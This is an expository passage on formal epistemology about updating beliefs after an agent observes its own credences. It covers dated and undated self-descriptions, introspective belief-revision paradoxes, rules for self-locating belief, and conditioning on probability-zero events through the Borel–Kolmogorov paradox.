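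The same formula works for the rain example if we add a possible fault. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.1 to a fault, independent of the weather, that would set its credence in rain to 0.63 whatever the forecast. Then the probability of a later credence of 0.63 is 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 = 0.442, and the probability of both that credence and rain is 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.246. An agent that finds its credence at 0.63, and has no other evidence, should therefore lower it to 0.246 / 0.442, or about 0.56. D is about 0.075, and it comes entirely from cases where the forecast was dry and the fault raised the credence anyway.

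An advantage of dated self-descriptions is that the agent can treat its later credence as a reading from an instrument that is sometimes wrong, and correct it by ordinary conditioning. It can also use its record of the earlier credence. For changes that the agent itself regards as unfavourable, such as forgetting or drunkenness, Spohn proposes a backward-looking counterpart of Reflection: given that my credence in A at time 0 was x, my credence in A now should be x. This principle supports returning to 0.3 after a fault.

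Harder cases mix the two kinds of change. If the agent suffers a fault and then hears a forecast, it should have the credence that the forecast would have led it to without the fault, which is neither its old credence nor its new one. Spohn has no general rule for finding this credence and thinks that such a rule would need different theoretical tools. Briggs's correction covers these cases if the agent assigned probabilities to the possible faults beforehand. But D is itself a ratio, with the prior probability of the later credence as its denominator, so it is undefined for a credence that the agent had ruled out.

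## What if the agent thinks of its state simply as its present one?

In the rain example with dates, the agent could use its observation of its own state at time 1 only because it knew the time was 1. An agent without a clock may not know the time. It can still observe its own state, but it can describe it only as "the one I am in now".

### Why a date may not replace "now"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reviews the examples that have persuaded many philosophers that no name, date or description can always replace words like "I" and "now". In one of the best known examples, John Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that shopper. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had forgotten who he was, he could even have believed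 that John Perry was making a mess and kept walking. He stops only when he comes to believe "I am making a mess".

The same can happen with time. An agent might know its whole history, including that its credence in rain is 0.3 before ten o'clock and 0.63 afterwards, and still not know whether ten o'clock has passed. If it observes "my credence in rain is now 0.63", it can work out that ten o'clock has passed, but that observation is undated. So even an agent with a perfect dated record needs some undated beliefs to connect the record to its present situation.

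### What conditionalization does to "now"

A world specifies what happens at every time, but not which time is now. To represent beliefs about "now", philosophers usually pair each world with a marked moment (and a person, whom we can ignore here). Let S be the claim "my credence in rain is now 0.3". S is true in the pairs where the agent's credence in rain at the marked moment is 0.3.

An agent with introspective certainty gives S probability 1 before the forecast. Conditionalization preserves certainties, so P(S | wet) = 1. After a wet forecast raises the agent's credence in rain to 0.63, S still has probability 1, and no later evidence of positive probability can lower it. The true description, "my credence in rain is now 0.63", therefore has probability 0, and the agent cannot conditionalize on it.

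Conditionalization can only discard pairs and rescale the probabilities of the rest, so it cannot move the marker from one moment to the next. Topey points out in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location* that someone who is certain on Sunday night that it is now Sunday night, and who then only conditionalizes, will still be certain on Monday morning that it is now Sunday night.

The agent that thought the weather office was closed had wrongly ruled out a future state. Here the agent has made no such mistake. S was true when the agent became certain of it, and the agent may have fully expected its credence to move to 0.63 or 0.097. The fault lies in the update rule, and it affects every agent that is certain of its present credences, thinks of them as present, and then learns something. (Weisberg's conditions for Reflection avoid it because they concern credences at stated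 times.)

### The same problem without probabilities

Logicians ran into this difficulty in theories of belief that use no numbers. The most influential is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. An AGM agent believes a proposition, disbelieves it or has no opinion, and the theory specifies how its beliefs should change when it accepts new information. Krister Segerberg later created *dynamic doxastic logic*, a formal language for such changes. Its full version also covers beliefs about one's own beliefs. We write B(A) for "the agent believes A", ¬ for "not", and [∗A] for "after the agent revises its beliefs by A".

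Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *DDL Unlimited*, consider an agent that has no opinion on whether it is raining in Lund. It is aware of this, so it believes that it does not believe that it is raining. Then someone tells it that it is raining. Three postulates apply:

- **Preservation:** if the new information is consistent with the agent's beliefs, the agent keeps all its old beliefs.
- **Success:** after revising by A, the agent believes A.
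- **Positive Introspection:** if the agent believes A, it believes that it believes A.

They also assume that the agent believes whatever follows logically from its beliefs. The contradiction then takes five lines.

1. ¬B(rain), ¬B(¬rain) and B(¬B(rain)). This is the starting point.
2. [∗rain] B(¬B(rain)). By Preservation, the old belief stays, because the agent did not believe that it was dry.
3. [∗rain] B(rain). This is Success.
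4. [∗rain] B(B(rain)). This follows from line 3 by Positive Introspection.
5. [∗rain] B(B(rain) and ¬B(rain)). This combines lines 2 and 4.

After learning an ordinary fact about the weather, the agent believes a contradiction. Without Positive Introspection, it still believes both that it is raining and that it does not believe it is raining. The Bayesian agent is in the same position when it has credence 0.63 in rain but is certain that its credence is 0.3. Preservation plays the same role here as the persistence of certainty does for credences.

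### Giving up the outdated belief first

An obvious reply is that an agent that learns it is raining should stop believing that it does not believe this. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1997) accordingly concluded in *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic* that Preservation must be given up. In *DDL Unlimited* they try out a replacement called *cautious expansion*, in which the agent removes the belief that it does not believe A before adding A to its beliefs.

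This works only if the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs are never false. Otherwise it might drop "I do not believe that it is raining" and keep "I believe that I do not believe that it is raining". But the assumption causes trouble when the new information is about the agent. Suppose someone truthfully tells the agent a Moore sentence, "It is raining and you do not believe it". (The sentence is about a belief in rain, so it is not self-referential.) By Success, the agent must come to believe both parts. It then believes that it is raining and falsely believes that it does not believe this, contradicting the assumption. Lindström and Rabinowicz prove that if such an agent can revise by any truth without becoming inconsistent, it must already believe every truth.

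Moore's sentence is also a problem for credences, even though its probability is positive. Suppose an agent with credence 0.3 in rain hears "It is raining and you are not now certain of it". The agent knows that it is uncertain, so the sentence has probability 0.3 and the agent can conditionalize on it. Afterwards the agent is certain of rain and also certain that it is not certain of rain. The formula can therefore give a definite but wrong answer even when it avoids 0/0.

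### Which state is a belief about?

An introspective agent has beliefs about its own state, and that state changes when the agent learns something. Lindström and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish the state in which the agent holds a belief (the *point of evaluation*) from the state the belief is about (the *point of reference*).

Let x be the total state of agent and world before the agent learns of the rain, and z the total state afterwards. In z, the agent can have beliefs about both x and z. Preservation and Success now govern only what it believes in z about x. Line 2 therefore means that in z the agent correctly believes that in x it did not believe it was raining. Line 3 means that in z it believes that it was raining in x, which is compatible with the belief in Line 2.

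Line 4 no longer follows. An agent in z that believes it was raining in x may well be aware of having this belief in z, but it need not think it already had the belief in x. Positive Introspection is plausible only when x and z are the same point. Moore's sentence becomes harmless too, because the agent comes to believe that it was raining and that it did not believe so at the time.

To describe the agent's beliefs about its new state, Lindström and Rabinowicz add a symbol, †, which makes the current point of evaluation the point of reference as well. The formula [∗rain] †B(¬B(rain)) means that after learning of the rain, the agent believes that it does not *now* believe it is raining. This would be a real paradox, but the postulates no longer imply the formula.

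But the postulates then don't cover the new state, which is what the agent wants to know about. Lindström and Rabinowicz propose *transfer principles* to carry beliefs about the old state over to the new one. For the outside world these are simple: changing one's mind does not change the weather, so an agent that believes it was raining in x should believe it is raining in z. Beliefs about beliefs are harder. After news about the weather in Sweden, I should still believe that I believe the earth is round, but I should no longer believe that I have no belief about whether it is raining there. They have no general principle that separates these cases, and they say that work remains to be done.

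A revision can also be about the new state from the start. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *Belief Change for Introspective Agents*, imagine a computer that must reorganise its beliefs so that it ends up believing A about the state it will then be in. If A is Moore's sentence, the computer cannot do this consistently, because nobody can consistently believe that sentence of the state they are in, even though it can be true of a state.

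The point of reference works much like a date. Enqvist and Olsson (2013), in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*, compare this system with a logic by Giacomo Bonanno in which every belief carries a number for its time. They translate the two-point system into the numbered one and prove that every valid inference remains valid. In the translation, the agent at time 1 believes that it is raining and that it did not believe this at time 0. The numbers only count revisions, so the agent needs no clock, but it must distinguish its state before a revision from its state after.

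Enqvist and Olsson find the same idea in a logic by Johan van Benthem, which distinguishes what an agent believes *on the supposition* that A from what it believes *after learning* A. This distinction also explains the error in the credences. P(S | wet) = 1 is correct as a supposition, because the agent's credence at the moment of supposing is 0.3 even if the forecast is going to be wet. The agent goes wrong if it uses that value as its credence in S after the forecast, when "my credence is now 0.3" describes a different state.

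### Segerberg's alternative

Segerberg's own solution, in *Moore problems in full dynamic doxastic logic* (2006), is to redefine revision so that an agent who learns A revises by "A, and I believe A" instead of by A alone. This blocks line 2. The agent in Lund believes that it does not believe that it is raining, so it also believes that "it is raining and I believe it" is false. The new information therefore contradicts its beliefs, so Preservation does not apply and the agent can give up its outdated belief about itself. Similar problems might seem to arise for beliefs about what one believes that one believes, but Segerberg shows that they cannot arise for an agent with consistent beliefs and Positive Introspection.

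Enqvist and Olsson object that Segerberg gives no independent reason for the new definition. They ask why learning that it is raining should always involve learning that one believes it. Many agents form beliefs routinely, without reflecting on them, and the proposal does not cover these agents. This is a fair criticism of a general theory of belief change, but it matters less here because the present problem arises only for an agent that notices its own state.

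Segerberg's proposal has a more serious drawback if we translate it into credences. An agent that is certain that its credence in rain is now 0.3 gives probability zero to "the forecast is wet, and my credence in rain is now 0.63". AGM can handle the corresponding case because its postulates require a consistent result even when the new information contradicts the agent's beliefs. The ratio formula, however, leaves credences conditional on a probability-zero event undefined. A Bayesian agent that followed Segerberg would have to update on such an event whenever it learned something that changed its credences.

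### Which certainties may an agent lose?

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, keeps the ratio formula and looks for a stable substitute for "now". In one of his examples, Olga wakes to find her clock blinking 6 a.m. The clock reset itself during the night, but she is certain it is wrong by no more than a few hours. She goes back to sleep and wakes again to find the clock blinking 2 p.m. When she first woke, she gave "the clock now reads 2 p.m." credence 0, so strict conditionalization leaves all her new credences undefined, including her credence that it is now afternoon.

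Titelbaum replaces it with two rules. *Limited Conditionalization* lets an agent conditionalize on what it has learned only if it has not lost any certainties in the meantime. Whether it has lost any depends on which claims we include in the model. The *Proper Expansion Principle* lets us carry results from a smaller set of claims over to a larger one. For each claim in the larger set, at each time, the smaller set must contain a claim that the agent is certain has the same truth value.

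For Olga, the calculation has three steps.

1. Set aside all claims about "now". This leaves stable claims such as "the second time Olga wakes, the clock reads 2 p.m." and "the second time Olga wakes, it is afternoon". She has lost no certainties about these.
2. Conditionalize. Her new credence that it is afternoon at her second waking is her old credence in this, given that the clock reads 2 p.m. at her second waking.
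3. Translate back. She is certain that this is her second waking, so she gives "it is now afternoon" the same credence.

The same method works for the rain agent, which can use "before the forecast" and "after the forecast" in place of clock times. The second step is the same calculation as with dates and gives 0.63 for rain. The agent knows that "now" is after the forecast, so it becomes certain that its credence is now 0.63 and gives up S. It remains certain that its credence *before the forecast* was 0.3.

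An agent may lose a certainty about "now" when it knows that the claim's truth value may have changed, while its certainties about stable claims persist. Titelbaum shows that it isn't enough to suspend conditionalization only when some claim goes from credence 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0. If we leave "the clock now reads 2 p.m." out of Olga's model, no claim makes such a jump, so she would conditionalize and her credence that it is now afternoon would stay at 0.

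The method needs a description that the agent is certain picks out the present moment, and sometimes no such description exists. In the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of that waking and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is, and nothing distinguishes one waking from the other.

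Titelbaum gives Beauty a description of today by adding a coloured paper to the room. The roll of a fair die determines whether it is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the reverse. If Beauty sees red, she can describe today as "the red-paper day". On Sunday, her probability of being awake on the red-paper day was 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails. Her credence in heads should therefore fall from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. Titelbaum argues that the paper makes no difference to what she should think about the coin, so her credence should also be 1/3 without it.

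Others disagree. David Lewis held that Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes. Joseph Halpern's update rule gives 1/2 without the paper and 1/3 with it. Titelbaum replies that under Halpern's rule, a fly buzzing into the room could change her credence in heads if she was not certain the same would happen at her other waking. This seems a strong objection to Halpern's rule, but it doesn't show that every alternative to 1/3 is implausible.

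An agent that can see its exact state can use that state as it would use the coloured paper, by describing the present as "the moment at which I am in this state". This description works if the agent is certain that it is in that state exactly once. Beauty cannot rely on it, since she may be in the same state on both days.

### What each remedy adds to conditionalization

Another option is to build the passage of time into the update rule. Schwarz proposes

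P₂(A) = P₁(+A | +E),

where P₁ and P₂ are the old and new credence functions, E is the new evidence, and +A is true at a moment if A is true at the next moment when the agent receives information. In the rain example, E is the wet forecast together with the sight of the new credence, and +E had probability 0.38. The rule gives 0.63 for rain and 1 for "my credence in rain is now 0.63".

Topey shifts claims by the time that has passed. If the agent was certain of "my credence in rain is now 0.3", then an hour later it should be certain of "my credence in rain was 0.3 an hour ago". Topey limits this treatment to agents that never lose track of time, and represents such an agent's state as a credence function together with the time, which the agent knows.

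| Remedy | What the agent must be able to tell | What it adds to conditionalization |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | what time it is | knowledge of the current time at each update |
| Lindström and Rabinowicz | its old state from its new one | transfer principles, so far only for the outside world |
| Segerberg | that it now believes what it has learned | conditional probabilities for null events |
| Titelbaum | which stable description fits "now" | translation into stable claims and back |
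| Schwarz | that this is the next moment of learning | a shift to that moment |
| Topey | how much time has passed | a shift by that amount |

Dating beliefs is therefore only one way to distinguish the two moments, and an agent without a clock can use another. An agent that dates its beliefs also has to replace one undated certainty, "it is now time 0", because conditionalization alone would preserve it forever.

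*Belief update* reports that philosophers widely agree that conditionalization is inadequate for beliefs about "now", but disagree about what should replace it. Many reject any rule that links such beliefs to earlier ones, and think these beliefs should depend only on the agent's present evidence. In the rain example, the rules of Titelbaum, Schwarz and Topey all give 0.63. The harder disputes concern agents like Beauty, who may have lost track of where they are in time.

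None of these three rules helps the agent that was certain the weather office was closed. It gave probability zero to "the next time I learn something, it will be a wet forecast", so Schwarz's rule divides zero by zero. Topey's shift changes which moment a claim is about, but the shifted claim still has probability zero. In Titelbaum's framework, the agent has lost a certainty about a stable claim, so Limited Conditionalization does not apply, and credences conditional on a probability-zero event are undefined.

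## Why does the prior not settle what to believe after a probability-zero event?

When the ratio formula gives 0/0, an obvious fix is to condition on a slightly larger event that has positive probability, and then shrink that event. In Hájek's example, we know that a random point between 0 and 1 is either 1/4 or 3/4. If we put an interval 0.01 wide around each number, the point is equally likely to fall in either interval, so given that it falls in one of them, the probability that it is near 1/4 is 1/2. Narrower intervals give the same result, which matches Hájek's intuition.

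But the intervals can have different widths. Suppose each one extends 1% of its midpoint's value to either side, as it would if our measuring instrument had an error proportional to the reading. The interval around 1/4 is then 0.005 wide and the interval around 3/4 is 0.015 wide, so the probability that the point is near 1/4 is 0.005 / 0.020 = 1/4. Shrinking the percentage doesn't change this. Both calculations use the same prior and shrink the intervals to the same two points, but they give different answers. This is a simple case of the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, named after the mathematicians Émile Borel and Andrei Kolmogorov.

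### A random point on a globe

In the usual version of the paradox, we pick a point at random on a globe, so that regions of equal area are equally likely to contain it. A great circle is a circle that cuts the globe in half. The equator is one, and each meridian forms another with the meridian opposite it. We then learn that the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. This event has probability zero, because a circle has no area. How likely is it that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator?

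We can approximate each half of the circle by a thin strip of longitude. A one-degree strip is about 111 km wide at the equator, half that at latitude 60°, and zero at the poles. The parts near the equator have more area, so they get more probability. As the strip narrows, the density at latitude φ stays proportional to cos φ, and the probability of being within 30° of the equator is sin 30° = 1/2.

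Alternatively, we can rotate the coordinates so that our circle becomes the equator of a new system, and approximate it by a thin band of new latitudes around it. This band has practically the same width all the way around, so each arc of the circle gets probability in proportion to its length. The arcs within 30 degrees of the old equator make up a third of the circle, so the answer is now 1/3. The prior doesn't determine which answer is right, since a uniform distribution on the globe is the same in both coordinate systems.

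Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the puzzle to a textbook Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Bertrand asked how likely two random points on a sphere are to lie within 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other. Comparing areas gives about 2.1 in a million. But Bertrand also reasoned that we can treat the great circle through the two points as known and equal arcs of it as equally likely. The circle contains 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes, and two of them touch the first point, which gives 2/2,160, more than 400 times as large. He thought both answers were equally valid and the question was ill posed.

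Borel replied in 1909 that only the comparison of areas was right. He said that to avoid a probability of zero, we must replace the great circle with a thin bundle of great circles that all pass through the first point. These circles are farthest apart 90 degrees from that point, so the second point is more likely to be there than near the first. Redoing Bertrand's calculation with the bundle gives 2.1 in a million again.

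### "No change" as a null event

The same thing can happen when an agent observes itself. Suppose an agent sums up its state in a single number and reads it twice, getting X₁ and then X₂. It expects the readings to be independent and to follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then learns that its state has not changed, so X₁ = X₂, but not what the readings were. What should it now believe about X₁?

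The agent only illustrates the mathematics, which comes from the statisticians Proschan and Presnell. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) uses the same mathematics as its opening example.

The joint density of the two readings is exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2) / 2π. Where both readings equal x, this is proportional to exp(−x²). The agent could check for a change by subtracting one reading from the other, and count the readings as equal if the difference is within some small tolerance ε. For each value x of X₁, the values of X₂ that pass this test fill an interval of length 2ε. This length is the same for every x, so as ε shrinks, the density of X₁ approaches

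exp(−x²) / √π.

Or the agent could divide one reading by the other, and count them as equal if the ratio is within ε of 1. The interval of passing values then has a length of about 2ε|x|, because a tolerance of 1% allows a gap of 0.02 near a reading of 2 but only 0.001 near a reading of 0.1. Matches near zero are therefore harder to get, and the density approaches

|x| exp(−x²).

This density is zero at x = 0, where the other density peaks. The chance that X₁ lies within 0.5 of zero is about 0.52 if the agent learns that the difference is zero, and about 0.22 if it learns that the ratio is one. But the difference is zero exactly when the ratio is one, except when both readings are zero, which has probability zero and does not affect these results.

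Bungert and Wacker (2022), in *The lion in the attic*, point out that this method can produce countless other answers. If we multiply the difference by any positive function g(X₁), the product is still zero exactly when the readings are equal. But the interval of passing values now has a length proportional to 1/g(x), so the density becomes proportional to exp(−x²)/g(x). By choosing g, we can obtain nearly any distribution. The last row of the table adapts one of Bungert and Wacker's examples.

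| What the agent observes | Length of the passing interval at reading x | Chance that X₁ is within 0.5 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ − X₂ = 0 | the same everywhere | 0.52 |
| X₁ / X₂ = 1 | proportional to the size of x | 0.22 |
| (X₁ − X₂) exp((X₁ + X₂)²) = 0 | proportional to exp(−4x²) | 0.89 |

A real agent's state usually resembles its state a moment earlier, so independent readings would be odd. Suppose instead that the agent gives probability 1/2 to its state not changing at all, and otherwise expects independent readings. Then "no change" has positive probability and the paradox disappears. After an exact match, the agent concludes that its state did not change. X₁ keeps its standard normal distribution, and the chance that it lies within 0.5 of zero is 0.38.

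Software can get even this kind of case wrong. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin determines how a number is chosen. If the coin lands heads, the number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If it lands tails, the number is either 0 or 1, with equal chances. When the number is exactly 1, the coin must have landed tails, because that result has probability 1/2 after tails and zero after heads. But programming languages that treat densities and probabilities alike give tails a probability of only 1/3.

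### Kolmogorov's answer

Kolmogorov discussed the sphere in the 1933 monograph that gave probability theory its standard axioms. He rejected the question because, in his view, we can't condition on an isolated event of probability zero. We can only condition on an experiment, which he represented as a partition of all the possibilities. If the experiment measures which meridian circle the point is on, the conditional density on each circle is proportional to cos φ. If it measures the point's latitude in the coordinates turned on their side, the distribution on our circle is uniform. These are different experiments, even though our circle is a possible result of both.

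*Conditioning using conditional expectations* (Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei, 2016) starts with the simplest partition, into A and not-A, where both have positive probability. We can record the probability of B given each in one function f, which equals P(B | A) in worlds where A is true and P(B | not-A) in the others. If we add up f over the worlds in A, weighting each by its probability, we get P(B | A) × P(A), which is P(A and B).

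For a quantity Y with a continuum of values, the definition runs in the opposite direction. A conditional probability of B given Y is *any* function f(Y) for which these sums come out right. That is, for every set S of values,

(sum of f(Y), weighted by probability, over the worlds where Y is in S) = P(B and Y is in S).

In the continuous case, the sum is an integral. *Conditional expectation* is the same construction with a numerical quantity in place of the event B. The definition doesn't require dividing by zero, and the Radon-Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a function exists.

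Let Y be the agent's credence in rain at time 1, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. If the agent satisfies Reflection on intervals, then f(y) = y is a conditional probability of rain given Y. For instance, f averages 0.51 between 0.50 and 0.52, and Y has a 1/30 probability of falling in that interval. Multiplying these gives 0.017, the agent's current credence that it will rain and that Y will fall in the interval. If Y turns out to be 0.5, f gives rain a probability of 0.5, even though Y = 0.5 had probability zero.

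In *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) defend this two-step procedure against a recent claim that conditional densities make Bayesian inference inconsistent. They say statisticians condition on the quantity Y, never on the event that Y = y. This gives a family of distributions, one for each value of Y, and statisticians then plug in the value they observed.

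### An answer for almost every value

The definition does not determine f at every value, because it constrains f only through sums. If we change f(0.5) to 0.9 and leave f unchanged elsewhere, no sum changes, because the value 0.5 has probability zero. The altered function is therefore also a conditional probability of rain given Y. Mathematicians call such functions *versions* of one another. Two versions can differ on any set of values with total probability zero, but nowhere else.

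Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a waiting time, such as the wait for a bus that arrives at an unknown rate. In their model, the expected rate after a wait of y minutes is 3/(2 + y) per minute, which is about 0.07 for a wait of 42 minutes. They then replace the distribution only at y = 42 with one whose expected rate is 1 per minute. The result is absurd as a response to a wait of exactly 42 minutes, but it satisfies the definition.

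This does not worry them. The family as a whole can be checked, since together with the distribution of Y it gives back the probabilities of ordinary events. A distribution for one isolated null event does not, and they take this as a reason not to want one. Their argument is good for a statistician who will apply the same family to many data sets, but it is less reassuring for an agent that has looked at itself once and found one particular value.

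In practice, continuity settles which version to use, because f(y) = y is the only one that doesn't jump anywhere between 0 and 0.6. Yan and colleagues show that, under suitable continuity conditions, the usual formula for a conditional density agrees with the limit of ordinary conditional probabilities as an interval around y shrinks. The units of Y don't matter either, so an agent could record its later credence c as a probability or as log-odds, the logarithm of c/(1 − c), and get the same answer. The choice only changes how fast the interval shrinks from each side.

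It is much better to condition on "my credence at time 1 is 0.5" than on "my state has not changed", because the first specifies a quantity and its value. The second specifies only a set of worlds, and many different quantities pick out that set.

### Does the answer depend on how one describes the event?

Many philosophers find Kolmogorov's answer unsatisfying. If "the difference is zero" and "the ratio is one" are true in the same worlds, it seems an agent's credences shouldn't depend on which description it uses. Gyenis and colleagues reply that the two calculations on the sphere are not two descriptions of one problem. A change of description would match the events of one partition with those of the other and preserve all their probabilities, but they prove that no such matching exists. In their view, the paradox is only apparent, and the feeling that the uniform answer must be right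 comes from the sphere's symmetry, which is not a probabilistic notion.

This reply holds for complete experiments, but it doesn't help someone who is given only the great circle. Gyenis and colleagues accept that the partition into meridians does not determine a distribution on any single circle until we choose a version, and they use further structure of the sphere to choose one. They also proposed a general method for extending a distribution from the events of an experiment to all events. Bungert and Wacker object that this method fails if the new distribution makes a null event certain, because all of the distribution's weight then lies where the versions can differ.

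Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, accepts that how an agent represents an event can rationally influence its credences. He compares the paradox to Frege's puzzles about names, in which someone can rationally believe that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is, although both are the planet Venus. He uses this point about representation to defend Kolmogorov's view that conditional probability depends on more than the event being conditioned on.

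This diagnosis suits the self-observing agent, which may know its state only as a difference or a ratio. It seems less suited to probabilities that are nobody's credences. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too*, argue that the paradox also arises for physical chances, such as those in a collision between a projectile and an obstacle, and that it is a puzzle whichever formal theory of probability one prefers. If they are right, taking conditional probability as basic won't resolve the paradox.

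### Borel's demand for a realistic measurement

Shafer and Vovk recount that Borel wanted not only a partition but also an account of how anyone would find out that the point lies on a given meridian. Astronomical observations measure an angle, and a fixed error in the angle corresponds to a greater distance at the equator than near the poles. Surveyors could instead lay a line of markers along each meridian, but they would have to make the markers thinner toward the poles to keep neighbouring lines apart. Either way, the observation is a strip that narrows toward the poles, which supports the cosine distribution. Someone who measured the distance from this one circle, with the same error everywhere, would have observed a band of constant width and should use the uniform distribution.

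An example by Paul Lévy shows why a partition alone may not be enough. Two numbers between 0 and 1 belong to the same class if their difference is rational. If we pick a number uniformly at random and learn that it is in the same class as π/4, we can't spread probability evenly over that class, because it is countably infinite. Under Kolmogorov's definition, the number is still uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives probability zero to the class we just learned it is in. Shafer and Vovk side with Borel and Lévy and reject the question, because such a class could not be the result of a real measurement, even as an idealisation.

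To meet Borel's demand, we must ask how the agent with two readings compares them. It should use the density for the difference if its error is the same size at every reading, and the density for the ratio if its error is proportional to the reading. If it receives only the message "no change" and doesn't know how anyone established this, it lacks the information to choose between them. Saad concludes that there is no canonical way to condition on two continuous quantities being equal.

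Suppose we fix a sequence of approximations E₁, E₂ and so on, which are events of positive probability that shrink to a null event E. Saad proves that even then, defining the new probability of every event A as the limit of P(A | Eₙ) never yields a probability function. Since E is null, P(E | Eₙ) = 0 for every n, so the limit gives E probability 0. But each Eₖ contains all the later ones, so the limit gives every Eₖ probability 1, and a probability function that does this must also give E probability 1, because the Eₖ shrink to E.

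The usual solution is to require only weak convergence, which means the limit has to be right for the averages of continuous quantities but not for every event. The distributions on the thin bands of the globe converge weakly to the uniform distribution on the circle, although each one gives the circle itself probability zero. So Saad's theorem rules out the naive definition by limits, but not the calculations on the sphere.

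### Adding a metric to the prior

Trésor and Lukashchuk propose stating the choice of approximation in advance, as part of the model. The modeller chooses a *metric* along with the prior, which is a rule that gives the distance between any two possibilities. They combine this with the principle of maximum entropy, under which we adopt the distribution that fits the new information and otherwise departs as little as possible from the prior. They measure this departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, taken under the new distribution.

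If an event A has positive probability, this principle leads back to the ratio formula, since of all the distributions that make A certain, the ordinary conditional distribution departs least from the prior. If A is null, every distribution that makes A certain has infinite divergence from the prior, so none of them is the closest. Trésor and Lukashchuk therefore approach A gradually:

1. Require only that the average squared distance from A be at most a small number σ². (They cap large distances for technical reasons, which doesn't affect the result.)
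2. Among the distributions that meet this requirement, take the one with the smallest divergence. There is exactly one. It multiplies the prior weight of each possibility x by a factor proportional to exp(−a d(x, A)²), where d(x, A) is the distance from x to A, and a is a number chosen to satisfy the requirement.
3. Let σ shrink to zero. Then a grows without limit and the probability gathers around A. If the distributions converge weakly, their limit is the new distribution given A.

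On the globe, this gives the uniform distribution on every great circle if we measure distance along the surface. If we measure distance on a flat map with latitude and longitude as its axes, it gives the uniform distribution on the equator and a density proportional to the cosine of latitude on a meridian. For the two readings, it gives the density for the difference if we use ordinary distance in the plane of X₁ and X₂, and the density for the ratio if we use distance in the plane whose axes are X₁ and the ratio.

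Bungert and Wacker had already used ordinary distance to single out a "canonical" answer, without the principle of maximum entropy. They also give a test for whether a quantity leads to this answer. As one moves away from the null event, the quantity must change equally fast everywhere along it, so that the approximating strips have constant width. The difference between the readings passes this test and the ratio fails it. But Bungert and Wacker's answer depends on which coordinates we regard as fundamental, just as Trésor and Lukashchuk's depends on the metric.

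Trésor and Lukashchuk admit that their method doesn't remove this choice, but they argue that it can be made on evidence, and they test this with simulated rotations. An analyst must infer an object's pitch from noisy readings of its orientation, knowing that its heading matches a given value. One instrument checks the heading by an angle in space, as a camera would, and another by the difference between two dial readings. In 2,000 trials at each noise level, the analyst's 90% intervals were well calibrated when the metric matched the instrument. The wrong metric made them miscalibrated, except when the noise was small.

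The evidence from real data is weaker. Geologists had measured the ancient magnetic field recorded in rocks at 11 sites. Metrics that account for the curvature of the sphere predicted new measurements better than a flat metric at 7 of these sites, and by a small margin on average. Trésor and Lukashchuk say the data set is too small for general conclusions.

The right metric for states of belief is less clear. Suppose an agent's credences in rain at two times are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and it learns that they are equal. If it measures distance between credences as a difference in probability, its earlier credence, c, remains uniformly distributed, and the chance that c was below 0.1 or above 0.9 is 0.2. If it measures distance in log-odds, a small fixed tolerance corresponds to a gap in probability proportional to c(1 − c), so the density of c becomes 6c(1 −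 c) and the same chance falls to 0.056. Both scales are in common use. An agent could test which one fits if it observed itself repeatedly with a known kind of error, but not from a single observation.

### States that the agent had ruled out altogether

All these methods concern null events in the *support* of a distribution, which is the set of points whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability. Every point of the globe is in the support of the uniform distribution, and so is every pair of equal readings in the example of X₁ and X₂. Choosing a quantity, a partition or a metric can give an answer for null events in the support, but not for those outside it.

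The agent whose later credence in rain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6 can observe a null event either inside or outside the support of its prior. If it finds its credence at 0.5, which is inside the support, the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 has probability 1/30, so the agent can condition on that interval and on ever narrower ones. If it finds its credence at 0.63, which is outside, the interval from 0.62 to 0.64 has probability zero, and so does every narrower one. The ratio formula gives 0/0 for each of these intervals, so there are no conditional probabilities to take a limit of. An interval wide enough to reach below 0.6 would have positive probability, but all of that probability would come from states the agent is not in.

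Conditional expectation does not settle the question either. Between 0 and 0.6, continuity requires f(y) = y. Above 0.6, any function is equally valid, because the range from 0.6 to 1 has probability zero. The function could keep rising, so that f(0.63) = 0.63, or fall, so that f(0.63) = 0.3, and it could be continuous in either case. The agent should have credence 0.63 if a forecast moved it and 0.3 if a fault moved it, and the prior allows both.

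Trésor and Lukashchuk define their method only for closed sets inside the support. An example shows why. Suppose an agent thought its later credence would be either 0.3 or 0.5, and it then observes 0.63. No distribution with finite divergence from the prior can bring the average distance from 0.63 below 0.13, so the requirement in the first step becomes impossible to meet. If we apply the exponential factors anyway and let a grow, all the probability moves to 0.5, and the agent ends up certain that it is in the nearest state it had thought possible instead of the state it observed.

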